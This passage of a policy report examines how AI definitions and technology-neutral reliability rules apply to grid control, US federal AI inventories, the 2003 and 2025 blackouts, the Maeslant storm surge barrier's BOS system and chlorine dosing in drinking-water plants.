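The use test might explain why Interior has no high-impact uses. These forecasts plainly rely on machine learning, so the definition of AI does not exclude them, but Interior could have decided that operators treat them as one input among several. The project's pilot status could excuse Reclamation from the minimum practices, but OMB still requires agencies to include pilots in their inventories.

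Incomplete reporting is another possibility. BABL AI's *U.S. Department of the Interior Outlines Progress in AI and Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a report in which the department's inspector general warned that Interior lacked a comprehensive inventory of its AI. Under McMaster's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan*, coordinators in each bureau gather the inventory entries. The public record does not show whether Interior assessed the Folsom forecasts and decided they were not AI, or never assessed them.

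Interior's statement means that it has no learned controller for dam gates that it regards as high-impact. The inventory would look the same whether the gates follow fixed release rules, which the definition excludes, or people operate them by hand, in which case there may be no AI to report.

TVA has not identified any high-impact AI either. It describes the category as uses that "directly affect individual rights or public safety". M-25-21 is broader because it does not require a direct effect and names critical infrastructure as well as public safety. If a learned forecast led TVA to schedule too little generation, the error would affect the grid first, and the public only if the reserves ran out. TVA's wording might exclude that forecast, while OMB's could include it if the forecast was a principal basis for the schedule.

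TVA also belongs to a hydropower industry group that worked with Reclamation on a year-long comparison of streamflow forecasts, some of which used machine learning. This shows interest in the technology, but not that TVA uses it to run its dams. TVA may have no machine-learning controllers, or it may have machine-learning forecasts that it considers advisory. Any protection relays with fixed settings would be outside the definition.

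Bonneville is part of the Energy Department, which reported 340 AI uses for 2025 and classifies some of them as high-impact. Bonneville, Reclamation and others ran a competition to estimate snow cover with machine learning. These estimates help predict how much water will reach the dams in spring. A model that makes them is AI under M-25-21, but the estimates are several steps away from any decision about the grid, so the model would probably fail the use test.

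Whether a Bonneville controller appears in the inventory depends first on how Bonneville's staff describe it. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) relies on the department's components to report their high-impact uses and gives them a checklist to help. The department's information office also asks for the checklist when it reviews purchases of AI. Both steps work only if someone has already recognised the system as AI. An engineer who regarded a learned voltage controller as ordinary automation might not report it.

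### Veterans Affairs hospitals

VA reported 367 AI uses for 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) counted 138 in active use and 72 retired. Since only 138 entries of any kind were active, at least 77 of the 215 high-impact entries were not. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* (2026) counts only the 174 high-impact tools in development or operation.

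REACH VET, one of VA's best-known systems, uses health records to find the 0.1% of veterans at the highest risk of suicide. Clinicians then decide how to help. VA emphasises that its staff always make the decisions about care, but this would not be enough to exempt REACH VET, because patient risk assessment is on the list of presumed uses and the model's ranking is at least a principal basis for deciding whom to contact.

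VA's high-impact list also includes "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", which appears from its name to be a cybersecurity tool that can act on what it detects. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a similar tool at a utility would not be a safety component if it served only cybersecurity.

VA classifies its Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note, as high-impact. Staff can also get a note or summary by pasting patient information into two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA did not classify either chat tool as high-impact, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

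The inspectors found 135 prompts in a shared staff library, and 79 of them were clinical. The most common clinical tasks were drafting notes and summarising care. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility.

All three tools are AI and VA runs them all, so neither the definition nor the operator test explains the difference. VA does have an argument under the use test, because a chat tool has no single purpose and most emails staff write with it endanger nobody. But M-25-21 classifies uses rather than products, so VA could apply the minimum practices to clinical notes without applying them to emails. OMB lets agencies report common drafting and summarising tools collectively, but not when the use is high-impact.

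The inspectors recommended that VA consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and VA agreed. They also found that VA had no way to label AI-written notes. If a chat tool left a drug allergy out of a summary and the patient was harmed, staff investigating might not be able to tell from the patient's record that AI had been involved.

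## Grid reliability rules and the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

The federal memorandum on AI imposes no obligations on private utilities, but they must follow the technology-neutral reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the North American grid. Congress made these standards mandatory after a blackout in 2003, in which overgrown trees short-circuited power lines while a stalled alarm program kept operators from noticing. Conventional equipment also caused the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and some of that equipment was operating exactly as configured.

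### How a stalled alarm program hid the failures of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand, lasted four days in some places and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

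The alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, warned operators when a line opened or a measurement crossed a preset limit. Shortly after 14:14 it stalled while processing one alarm, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its memory buffers. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid data, but the operators received no more warnings, and FirstEnergy had no system to alert them that the alarm program had stopped.

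| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls |
| 14:27 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree, opens and closes again |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A second line hits a tree and stays open, at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
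| 15:32 | A third line hits a tree and stays open, at 88% of its rated load |
| 15:41 | The line that touched a tree at 14:27 opens for good, at 93% of its emergency rating |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | Another major line opens, and the failures spread beyond Ohio |

Each time a line opened, the remaining lines had to carry its power as well. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about the first tree contact, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Technicians had received automatic pages about the failed servers but did not tell the control room. By 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and the Task Force thought even that might have been too late. After 16:06, protection relays disconnected lines and power stations across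 the region to save them from damage.

The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. It had a state estimator, a program that fits a mathematical model of the grid to the available measurements to calculate unmeasured voltages and flows. To fix an error, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. MISO's staff noticed at about 14:40 and switched it back on, but the program still could not reach a solution because its model showed a failed line in southern Ohio as working. They corrected the model only after 15:29, and MISO could not resume checking for dangerous overloads until 15:41.

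The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traced the alarm failure to a fault in about four million lines of code. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions of people and organisations. The sequence of events supports NERC. The three lines were carrying loads within their emergency ratings and would not have failed if FirstEnergy had trimmed the trees. Operators who knew the alarms were down could also have checked the readings by hand.

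FirstEnergy's alarm program contained no AI in any ordinary sense. It was part of a system installed in 1995, and it compared readings with fixed limits. MISO's state estimator came closer to AI. It did not learn from data, but it used a human-built model to estimate unmeasured quantities from its inputs, which fits the OECD's broad account of inference. A law based on that account could have covered the estimator but not the alarm program, even though the Task Force ranked FirstEnergy's computer failures among the most important causes of the 2003 blackout.

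### Voltage control and protection settings in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. They lost all the demand they were supplying, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, as EU law requires. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's first caused by excessive voltage.

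Voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded. To hold it down, grid operators rely on equipment that absorbs reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output:

$$Q = P \tan\varphi$$

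Here *Q* is the reactive power absorbed, *P* is the plant's output and *φ* is an angle that the operator sets once. Suppose the setting makes tan *φ* equal to 0.2. A group of plants generating 500 MW then absorbs 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. If the plants stop generating because the market price has fallen, they also stop absorbing, and the voltage rises. A plant in voltage control mode would follow a different rule,

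$$Q = k\,(V - V_0)$$

where *V* is the measured voltage, *V*₀ is the target and *k* sets how strongly the plant responds. Such a plant absorbs more as the voltage climbs, whatever its output. Both formulas are conventional control, and an engineer could have written either on the back of an envelope.

In the half hour before the collapse, power had twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and absorbed proportionally less reactive power. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation because the voltage was too high. Within about twenty seconds, another 727 MW near Badajoz and 928 MW across the south and west had also disconnected. Each disconnection further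 reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage at the remaining plants. At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

Protection settings made the chain reaction easier to start. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, while some generators had to stay connected only up to 435. A plant could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. The panel also found that some plants disconnected below the required threshold, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

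Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power. Its shunt reactors, coils that draw reactive power from the grid, were only about 58% in use at 12:32, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand. Several large conventional power stations also absorbed less than they should have, and Spanish rules set no financial penalty for this. Automatic schemes in both countries cut off customers as intended, but, like the British scheme of 2019, they were designed for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which is the wrong remedy for high voltage.

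The causes the panel identified were fixed formulas, fixed thresholds, manual switches and human decisions, with no learned model among them. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not establish why some units disconnected, because their owners had no recordings of the fault. A learned controller at one of those plants therefore cannot be ruled out, but the panel's explanation does not require one.

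A law on AI would therefore have done little to prevent this blackout. Technology-neutral rules covered the plants that mattered, but they failed, partly because they prescribed the wrong behaviour and partly because nobody enforced them. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the Spanish grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, are voltage control mode, automatic switching of reactors and checks of protection settings.

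### From voluntary rules to binding standards

NERC's rules were also voluntary in 2003, and they did not specify how far trees must be from a line. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under this section, NERC drafts standards that become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

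In 2007, FERC called the first standards for automatic grid schemes "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable, according to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. FERC approved a complete replacement only in September 2017, in *Order No. 837*.

The standards select equipment by its size, its effect and its job:

- The bulk system they protect consists mainly of lines and equipment at 100 kilovolts or more, with further size limits for generators. It excludes local distribution.
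- The cybersecurity standards cover a computer if its loss or misuse would harm the bulk system within 15 minutes of the moment it was needed.
- The standard that FERC approved in 2017 covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting generators or customers.

A neural network or a relay that can disconnect a power station meets the 15-minute test. Software that forecasts next week's demand probably does not meet it, whether it is a neural network or a spreadsheet, because people have days to notice a mistake.

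### One scheme with a fixed and a learned trigger

Suppose a power station has four units of 200 MW each, and two lines connect it to a city. Each line can carry 500 MW. If one line opens while the station is running at full output, all 800 MW will flow through the other and overload it by 60%. A remedial action scheme can prevent this by disconnecting *n* units, where

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{P - C}{u} \right\rceil$$

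*P* is the station's output, *C* is the capacity of the remaining line, *u* is the size of a unit, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here (800 − 500) / 200 is 1.5, so the scheme disconnects two units and the line carries 400 MW.

In the learned version, a neural network trained on thousands of simulated faults uses data on power flows, voltages and weather from across the region to determine how many units to disconnect. On a cold, windy day the remaining line might safely carry 600 MW, so the network could disconnect one unit instead of two, leaving the city another 200 MW. In conditions unlike any in its training, it might disconnect nothing during a fault, or disconnect all four units when nothing is wrong.

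Both versions appear to be remedial action schemes. The owner of the learned version could argue that a neural network does not detect "predetermined" conditions, since nobody listed the patterns it reacts to. That argument is weak, because the owner still decided in advance that the scheme should respond to the loss of a line. If the argument succeeded, though, the standard would have a small gap in its definition too.

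NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires owners to submit a scheme's detection logic and settings to the regional reliability coordinator before switching the scheme on. The coordinator has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve every problem it finds. A fixed formula is easy to check, but a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a file of neural network weights, which would satisfy the same requirement. The review checklist has no item on training data or on faults absent from that data. The coordinator would have to know to request this information under its general power to ask about any aspect of the scheme.

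The standard's requirement on accidental operation suits a neural network much better. At least every five years, planners must check that the grid would remain stable if a single malfunctioning component set off the scheme by mistake. They can do this without understanding the network's weights, by simulating the sudden loss of all 800 MW, the worst the scheme could do, and seeing whether the failure spreads. A careful coordinator should insist on the simulation even though the owner might object that a network that runs correctly but gives a wrong answer has not malfunctioned, because the grid would lose the same 800 MW either way.

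Planners must also check that the scheme would still work if one component failed. Engineers often meet this requirement by installing a duplicate. That works for relays because two rarely break at once, but two copies of the same neural network will make the same mistake at the same moment. FirstEnergy's backup server failed in much this way in 2003, thirteen minutes after it took over the stalled program. The fixed formula would be a better backup because it could disconnect two units whenever a line opened and the network had not reacted.

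Every six years the owner must test the scheme by feeding it known conditions and checking that it takes the expected action. Six cases are enough for the fixed formula: the loss of either line with output below 500 MW, between 500 and 700 MW, or above 700 MW. No comparable list exists for the neural network, whose response may depend on hundreds of measurements. The owner may also count a correct response to a real fault as a test. That is fair evidence that the fixed scheme's wiring and logic work, but little evidence of how the neural network would respond to a different fault.

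The hardest question is whether retraining the neural network requires a new review. A change to the scheme's logic does, unless it corrects an existing error, but a change to a trigger level does not. NERC's example of an exempt change is lowering the level at which a scheme arms itself from 500 to 450 MW. That changes one number with a predictable effect, whereas retraining can alter the response to every fault. Retraining more closely resembles using a replacement relay to add new logic, which NERC treats as a modification that needs review. An owner could still describe the new weights as new settings, or as the correction of an error if the old network had just disconnected a unit wrongly. Neither description is convincing, but if a coordinator accepted one, a network that nobody outside the company had reviewed could run for up to five years before the next evaluation.

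The duty to investigate works for both versions. Within 120 days of each time the scheme operates or fails to operate, the owner must analyse whether the conditions justified it, whether it helped and whether it did harm. The owner must also establish whether the scheme "responded as designed". That question is easy to answer for a formula but nearly meaningless for a neural network, because engineers design the network's training rather than its response.

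The standard works well where it limits the damage a scheme can do, but poorly where it assumes that someone can read the scheme's logic. NERC could fix much of this weakness by requiring extra evidence for any scheme whose response a reviewer cannot work out from its documentation, and it would not need to define AI to do so.

### Machine learning in the control room

Schemes with learned triggers seem to exist mostly in research. A report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory names a project on emergency grid control through deep reinforcement learning. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, by the IEEE PSRC, a committee of protection engineers, lists early detection of voltage instability among emerging applications. Such a tool might have been useful in Spain, where the voltage rose for about a minute before the first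 large disconnection, but someone would still have had to act on its warning by hand.

Grid operators have more immediate uses for software that advises people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the company that runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a way to improve forecasts and give operators real-time recommendations. NERC's own white paper, as summarised by the American Public Power Association, connects the interest in machine learning to the growing complexity of running the grid. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the Energy Department, emphasises how AI could support reliability. These documents create no duties, but an operator who follows bad advice from a neural network must still keep the grid within its limits.

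That leaves the advice less closely regulated than the automatic scheme, yet software that controls nothing can still do damage. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm program did so by leaving operators with a false picture of the grid. Someone could have noticed that failure, because pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines for minutes at a time. Bad advice from a neural network, like a bad dispatch, can be harder to notice because it can look the same as good advice.

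### What the size thresholds leave out

The standard for remedial action schemes is stricter for larger schemes. A coordinator can designate a scheme as "limited impact" if its failure could not cause cascading or instability. The owner then tests it every twelve years instead of six, and planners skip the detailed checks of single-component failures. In western North America, older schemes could start with this status if, among other conditions, their failure would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of demand and less than 1,000 MW of generation. The scheme at the 800 MW power station might have qualified, whichever trigger it used.

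Local distribution networks are not part of the bulk system. If a company controls 20,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each and its software switches them all from charging to discharging at once, the balance of supply and demand on the grid shifts by 200 MW, as much as one unit of the power station produces. The standards for bulk equipment do not cover these batteries, because each one is far below the threshold. This is true whether the software follows an engineer's timetable or uses a neural network trained on electricity prices. State regulators oversee distribution, however, and may set their own requirements.

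Small equipment contributed to the blackout in Spain. As the voltage rose, net demand on the distribution networks grew by roughly 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels were disconnecting automatically. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect the panels to the grid, showed that the disconnections tracked the voltage. Most of these installations were smaller than 1 MW, and grid operators could neither see nor control them. Thousands of household systems with similar thresholds can disconnect within seconds of each other, even though one household's panels are harmless.

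The panel recommends new technical requirements to keep small solar installations connected through brief periods of high voltage. These would apply whether an inverter uses a fixed threshold or a learned controller. A wider definition of AI would not cover the rooftop solar installations in Spain unless it included devices that switch off at a set voltage.

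## Automatic control of a storm surge barrier and of drinking water

Dutch law limits how often a storm surge barrier may fail to close. Like the North American grid standards, this limit applies regardless of the technique used to control the equipment. The Maeslant barrier has two floating doors that can shut the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. Each is 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, according to *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch infrastructure agency. The agency leaves the decision to close the doors to a computer system called BOS.

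BOS predicts the water level from data such as wind speed and direction. It closes the barrier if the predicted level is above 3.00 metres in Rotterdam or 2.90 metres in Dordrecht, measured from the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. BOS also controls the smaller Hartel barrier nearby. The two barriers protect more than two million people, according to *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a review by Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, which advises the Dutch government on its computer projects.

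The designers chose a computer to control the barrier because people make mistakes. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) gives a human failure rate of one in a thousand for complex tasks such as deciding when to close the barrier and closing it. An unnecessary closure also does harm, because it stops shipping and can trap the Rhine's water behind the doors.

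### The closure of 21 December 2023

BOS first closed the barrier automatically at its normal threshold during storm Pia. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, give the sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | BOS pages the operating team and expects to close at 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping within two hours |
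| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The doors float out of their docks into the channel |
| 20:40 | The doors begin to fill with water and sink |
| 21:30 | Both doors rest on the bottom |
| 02:00 | The river side now stands higher than the sea side |
| 04:00 | The doors are afloat again, and half an hour later they are back in their docks |

BOS directed the whole closure. The team on site was there to step in if BOS crashed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but did not need to.

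BOS sends commands to the barrier's own control system, which directs a third system that drives the doors. After BOS sends the command to fill the docks, it receives one signal when filling starts and another when filling ends, according to Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*.

A few centimetres in a forecast can decide whether the barrier closes. The national warning service, which makes its own forecasts, expected exactly 3.00 metres in Rotterdam if the barriers stayed open. Its forecasts for the main coastal stations during the storm ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 too high. Because the barrier closed, the water in Rotterdam peaked at 2.44 metres, and nobody could measure how high it would have risen if the barrier had stayed open. This makes it harder for engineers to check whether the command to close was right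 than whether the doors closed on command.

The barrier's record in storms is short. Rijkswaterstaat dates the first closure to 2007, and Goorden and colleagues mention a storm closure in January 2018. But *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, by Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, reports that until December 2023 every closure was either a test or the result of an operator's intervention. BOS had been in service for 25 years before it closed the barrier in a storm without an operator's intervention.

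### Formal methods and the rules they missed

Formal methods describe software in mathematical language, so that engineers can check a design before anyone writes the program. The BOS team used Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, to specify what each function should do with its inputs. They used Promela to describe how the parts of the system exchange messages, and a tool called Spin to search that description for deadlocks, in which each part waits for another and none can continue.

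Spin found significant errors and omissions in early designs. The tool for Z was weaker. It caught simple mistakes, such as a variable of the wrong type, but the team had to search by hand for situations that a specification did not cover. Chaudron and colleagues count 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of program code, and report that "not a single line of program code was completely proved correct". Computer scientists later compared one component, which determines whether the water will rise too high, with its Z specification and found some discrepancies.

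The most important part that the original team never formalised is the BOS script, the module containing the rules for when and how to operate the barrier. Goorden and colleagues had to work from written descriptions, which list steps in order without always explaining why the order matters. They first assumed that BOS must wait for the port to confirm a message before it fills the docks. Experts on the system corrected them, explaining that BOS issues a warning and carries on if no confirmation arrives in time. A new program built on the first assumption could have left Rotterdam unprotected if a message was lost.

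Few people in industry can still read the old specifications. In 2023 the advisory body found a similar problem in two systems below BOS, which control the Hartel barrier and the drive of the Maeslant doors. Their documentation left 92 questions about how they work unanswered, and the test environment did not match the engineers' reconstruction of the software's functions. An inspector can in principle read fixed rules, but only if someone has kept an accurate copy.

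### How often the barrier may fail

The published failure targets differ, partly because some concern the software and others the whole barrier, including its power supply and machinery.

| Source | What it covers | Failure to close | Failure to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudron and colleagues | BOS software, target | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Goorden and colleagues | The system, target | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
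| Original requirement | Whole barrier | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Estimate for 2006 | Whole barrier | At most 1 in 100 | Not given |
| Current legal limit | Whole barrier | 1 in 100 | None |

The builders set the stricter target for opening because rising river water could press on the doors from behind and destroy the barrier. Goorden and colleagues cite earlier papers on the same project for their figures, so one of the two accounts of the software's closing target is probably wrong.

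The Maeslant barrier met neither its closing nor its opening requirement. An outside review judged one failure in a hundred closures realistic after improvements to maintenance, which is ten times the rate originally allowed (Bijl, 2006, *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*). Bijl calculated that this increase would raise the water levels used to assess the dikes by up to 20 centimetres along the channel as far as Rotterdam. At one failure in fifty, the rise would be almost 40 centimetres.

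Testing alone cannot show that the barrier meets even the weaker limit. If each closure fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* closures in a row without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Engineers need 299 closures without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, because the chance of that many successes in a row at that rate is just under 5%. The barrier makes one full test closure a year. After 26 successful ones, engineers could rule out only failure rates above about 11%. To show that the software meets its target of 1 in 10,000, they would need almost 30,000 closures without a failure.

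Engineers therefore estimate the failure rate from the parts. A fault tree sets out which combinations of failures would keep the barrier open and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the software fails to close the doors once in 1,000 storms, and the staff then fail to close them by hand in one of every 10 such cases. Both fail once in 10,000 storms if the failures are independent. If a power cut can disable the software and the manual controls together, the barrier will stay open more often than that.

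A learned version of BOS would make the fault tree harder to defend. Engineers could train it on thousands of simulated storms and count its errors, but the count would be only as accurate as the simulator, and they would have almost no real closures to check it against.

### Human-written rules or an expert system

The EU's definition of AI excludes systems that run only on rules people wrote, but includes some that reason from knowledge people encoded. BOS has features of both kinds of system. People wrote its decision rules and divided them into phases small enough for one engineer to manage. In the end it compares a water level with a fixed threshold, as the Chinese pumping station does with its threshold of 0.8 metres.

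Unlike the pumping station, BOS acts on a future water level, which it predicts with a flood simulation. Predictions and decisions are both among the outputs in the legal definition. The simulation is a hand-built model, like the state estimator that MISO used in 2003. Under the OECD's memorandum, which covers hand-built models, BOS is probably an AI system.

BOS is probably not an AI system under EU law. The rules in its script prescribe steps in a procedure, whereas an expert system combines rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. The best argument for counting it as AI is its simulation, because recital 12 mentions "modelling" as one way in which AI goes beyond basic data processing. But if any calculation with a physical model counted, much of the ordinary engineering software that the recital was meant to leave out would count too.

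A safer way of writing the rules could change the answer. Goorden and colleagues tested supervisory control synthesis, in which engineers describe the equipment and the requirements it must meet, and a program derives the control logic. They wrote 19 component models and 95 requirement models for part of the BOS script. The program took a couple of seconds to produce a supervisor, which blocks any command that would break a requirement. The supervised system has about 8 million possible states, too many to list by hand.

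Deriving the supervisor from stated requirements resembles inference from a "symbolic representation of the task", which recital 12 includes, and the Commission looks for inference mainly during a system's development. Rijkswaterstaat could reply that people defined every requirement and the program only worked out what follows from them. A court might accept this, though expert systems also work out what follows from encoded knowledge. The method guarantees that the supervisor respects the requirements, so adopting it might bring the barrier's software under the definition while making that software easier to trust.

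### Flood defence and the "supply of water"

Even a neural network that decided when to close the barrier would probably not be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties. The closest uses in Annex III are water supply and road traffic, but the barrier does not supply water, and it stops ships rather than road vehicles.

Annex III requires a component intended for managing or operating the water supply, and Rijkswaterstaat does not operate the barrier for that purpose. A lawyer could argue that the barrier still protects the supply indirectly. Bijl's study area includes a drinking-water reservoir on a river behind the barrier, where the water level depends slightly on how reliably the doors close. The European Commission's draft guidelines also treat a prediction of sewer overflow as high-risk if the overflow affects drinking water. But if protecting a reservoir were enough, a dike would also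 count as part of the water supply.

| Test | Present BOS | BOS with a learned closing decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of AI | Probably fails | Passes |
| Annex III, supply of water | Not reached | Probably fails |
| Dutch limit on failure to close | Applies | Applies |

The list of uses is therefore a more serious obstacle than the definition. A barrier's failure could endanger far more people than the failure of a town's chlorine controller, yet the controller is probably high-risk if it learned from data and a designated critical entity runs it. The Commission could close this gap without changing the definition, because Article 7 of the Act lets it add uses within the areas that Annex III already names, including critical infrastructure.

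### What Dutch law checks

The Dutch rules on flood defence set two limits for the barrier. One is the chance per year that it loses its ability to hold back water, for example because a door collapses. The other is the chance that it fails to close each time closing is necessary. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) explains how the government derived the yearly limit:

$$P(F_b) \le \frac{P_{max}}{10 \cdot P(F_a \mid F_b)}$$

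*P*(*F<sub>b</sub>*) is the yearly chance that the barrier fails, *P<sub>max</sub>* is the permitted yearly chance of a flood behind the dikes, and *P*(*F<sub>a</sub>*|*F<sub>b</sub>*) is the chance that the dikes fail if the barrier has failed. Suppose the permitted chance of a flood is 1 in 10,000 a year and half of all barrier failures would lead to one. The barrier's chance of failure may then be at most 1 in 50,000 a year. This limit includes a factor of 10 to keep the barrier's contribution to the flood risk small enough for the dikes' managers to ignore.

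Twice a year, Rijkswaterstaat uses fault trees to report the chance that the barrier will fail to close, and every twelve years it reports to parliament on whether the barrier meets the legal limits. The law sets no limit on failure to open, although the builders of BOS considered that the greater danger. This gap is unrelated to AI, and Rijkswaterstaat's evaluation recommends measurable requirements for failure to open where they matter.

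The law also does not prescribe how to write the software. The builders followed a draft of the functional safety standard now called IEC 61508, which grades safety systems by how reliable they must be. BOS is in the highest of the four grades, for which the standard "highly recommended" formal methods, inspection and an independent test team. These recommendations concern how people design and check software, so they would need additions to cover a system whose behaviour comes from training.

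Outside reviewers do examine the software, but project by project. In its 2023 review, the advisory body found that none of about 2,100 incidents at the two barriers over twelve years came from errors in the control software it examined. It advised Rijkswaterstaat to keep that software and replace only the hardware, since new software would still have to be proven reliable. The finding is encouraging but limited, because the reviewers obtained only a small part of the log files and did not review BOS. According to 1848.nl's *Resultaten Onderzoek Adviescollege ICT-toetsing naar vervanging BESW (Bediening- en Besturingssysteem Waterweg)* (2026), the government sent parliament a further review in September 2026, on the system between BOS and the drive of the doors.

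A binding limit does not guarantee compliance. The Maeslant barrier did not meet the requirements in 2024, and Rijkswaterstaat fixed the most urgent problems that September. In 2025 two of the country's six storm surge barriers did not meet their legal requirements, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), which does not name them. Harold van Waveren, Rijkswaterstaat's senior adviser on flood safety, told the programme that the Maeslant barrier's software is due for replacement and poses the greatest risk, but that staff can bypass it and close the barrier by hand. The designers had considered human control too unreliable to use alone.

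### An American drinking water plant

American water law also regulates results more closely than control software. Suppose a town's plant takes water from a river and a neural network sets the chlorine dose. Under the federal rules for surface water, the chlorine in the water leaving the plant may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. If the level falls below 0.2 at all, the plant must tell the state by the end of the next business day. The same rules would apply if an engineer set the dose.

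The number of people a plant serves determines how soon anyone would notice that chlorine dosing had stopped. A plant serving more than 3,300 people must measure the chlorine continuously. A smaller one may instead take one to four samples a day, depending on its size. If a village plant samples once a day at nine in the morning and its controller stops dosing at one in the afternoon, unchlorinated water can flow into the pipes for 20 hours before anyone measures it.

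An overdose of chlorine can also stay within the limit, which is a yearly average of 4 milligrams per litre in the pipes. If the level were 10 for one day and 1 for the other 364, the average of the daily values would be about 1.02. The plant would not have exceeded the limit, even though the water might have tasted unpleasant enough for customers to complain.

The Safe Drinking Water Act also relies on human operators, whom states certify under federal minimum standards. A state without an adequate certification programme can lose part of its federal funding for waterworks. Certification shows that an operator understands disinfection, but not that the operator can recognise when the water differs from any in a neural network's training data.

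America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 comes closest to mentioning the controller explicitly. It requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience, including those of "electronic, computer, or other automated systems". This duty applies whether the automated system uses a fixed rule or a neural network. Water systems must review the assessment every five years, and the second round was due on 30 June 2026 for those serving fewer than 50,000 people.

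But the act concentrates on deliberate attacks and natural hazards. A utility could examine whether a hacker might change the chlorine dose but not test whether the controller might set a wrong dose by itself. The utility also sends the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) only a certificate that it has completed the assessment, so no federal official has to read the assessment itself.

### Who looks at the control software

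State inspectors visit most community water systems at least every three years, and federal rules require them to cover "pumps, pump facilities, and controls," among other things. An inspector can check that a dosing pump and its alarm work, but the rules do not require a review of the program that controls them. In March 2023 EPA told states to include the cybersecurity of control equipment in these inspections, an instruction that concerned attacks on the controls, not mistakes in their logic. Three states and two water associations sued, a federal court suspended the instruction, and EPA withdrew it that October.

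Some states go further when they approve a plant's design. Ten states around the Great Lakes and the upper Mississippi publish joint waterworks standards with the Canadian province of Ontario, including a policy for unattended treatment plants. Such a plant must shut down automatically on any major alarm and may not restart by itself. Staff must be able to test the alarms and run every process by hand, and a certified operator must visit daily. States differ in how far these standards bind utilities.

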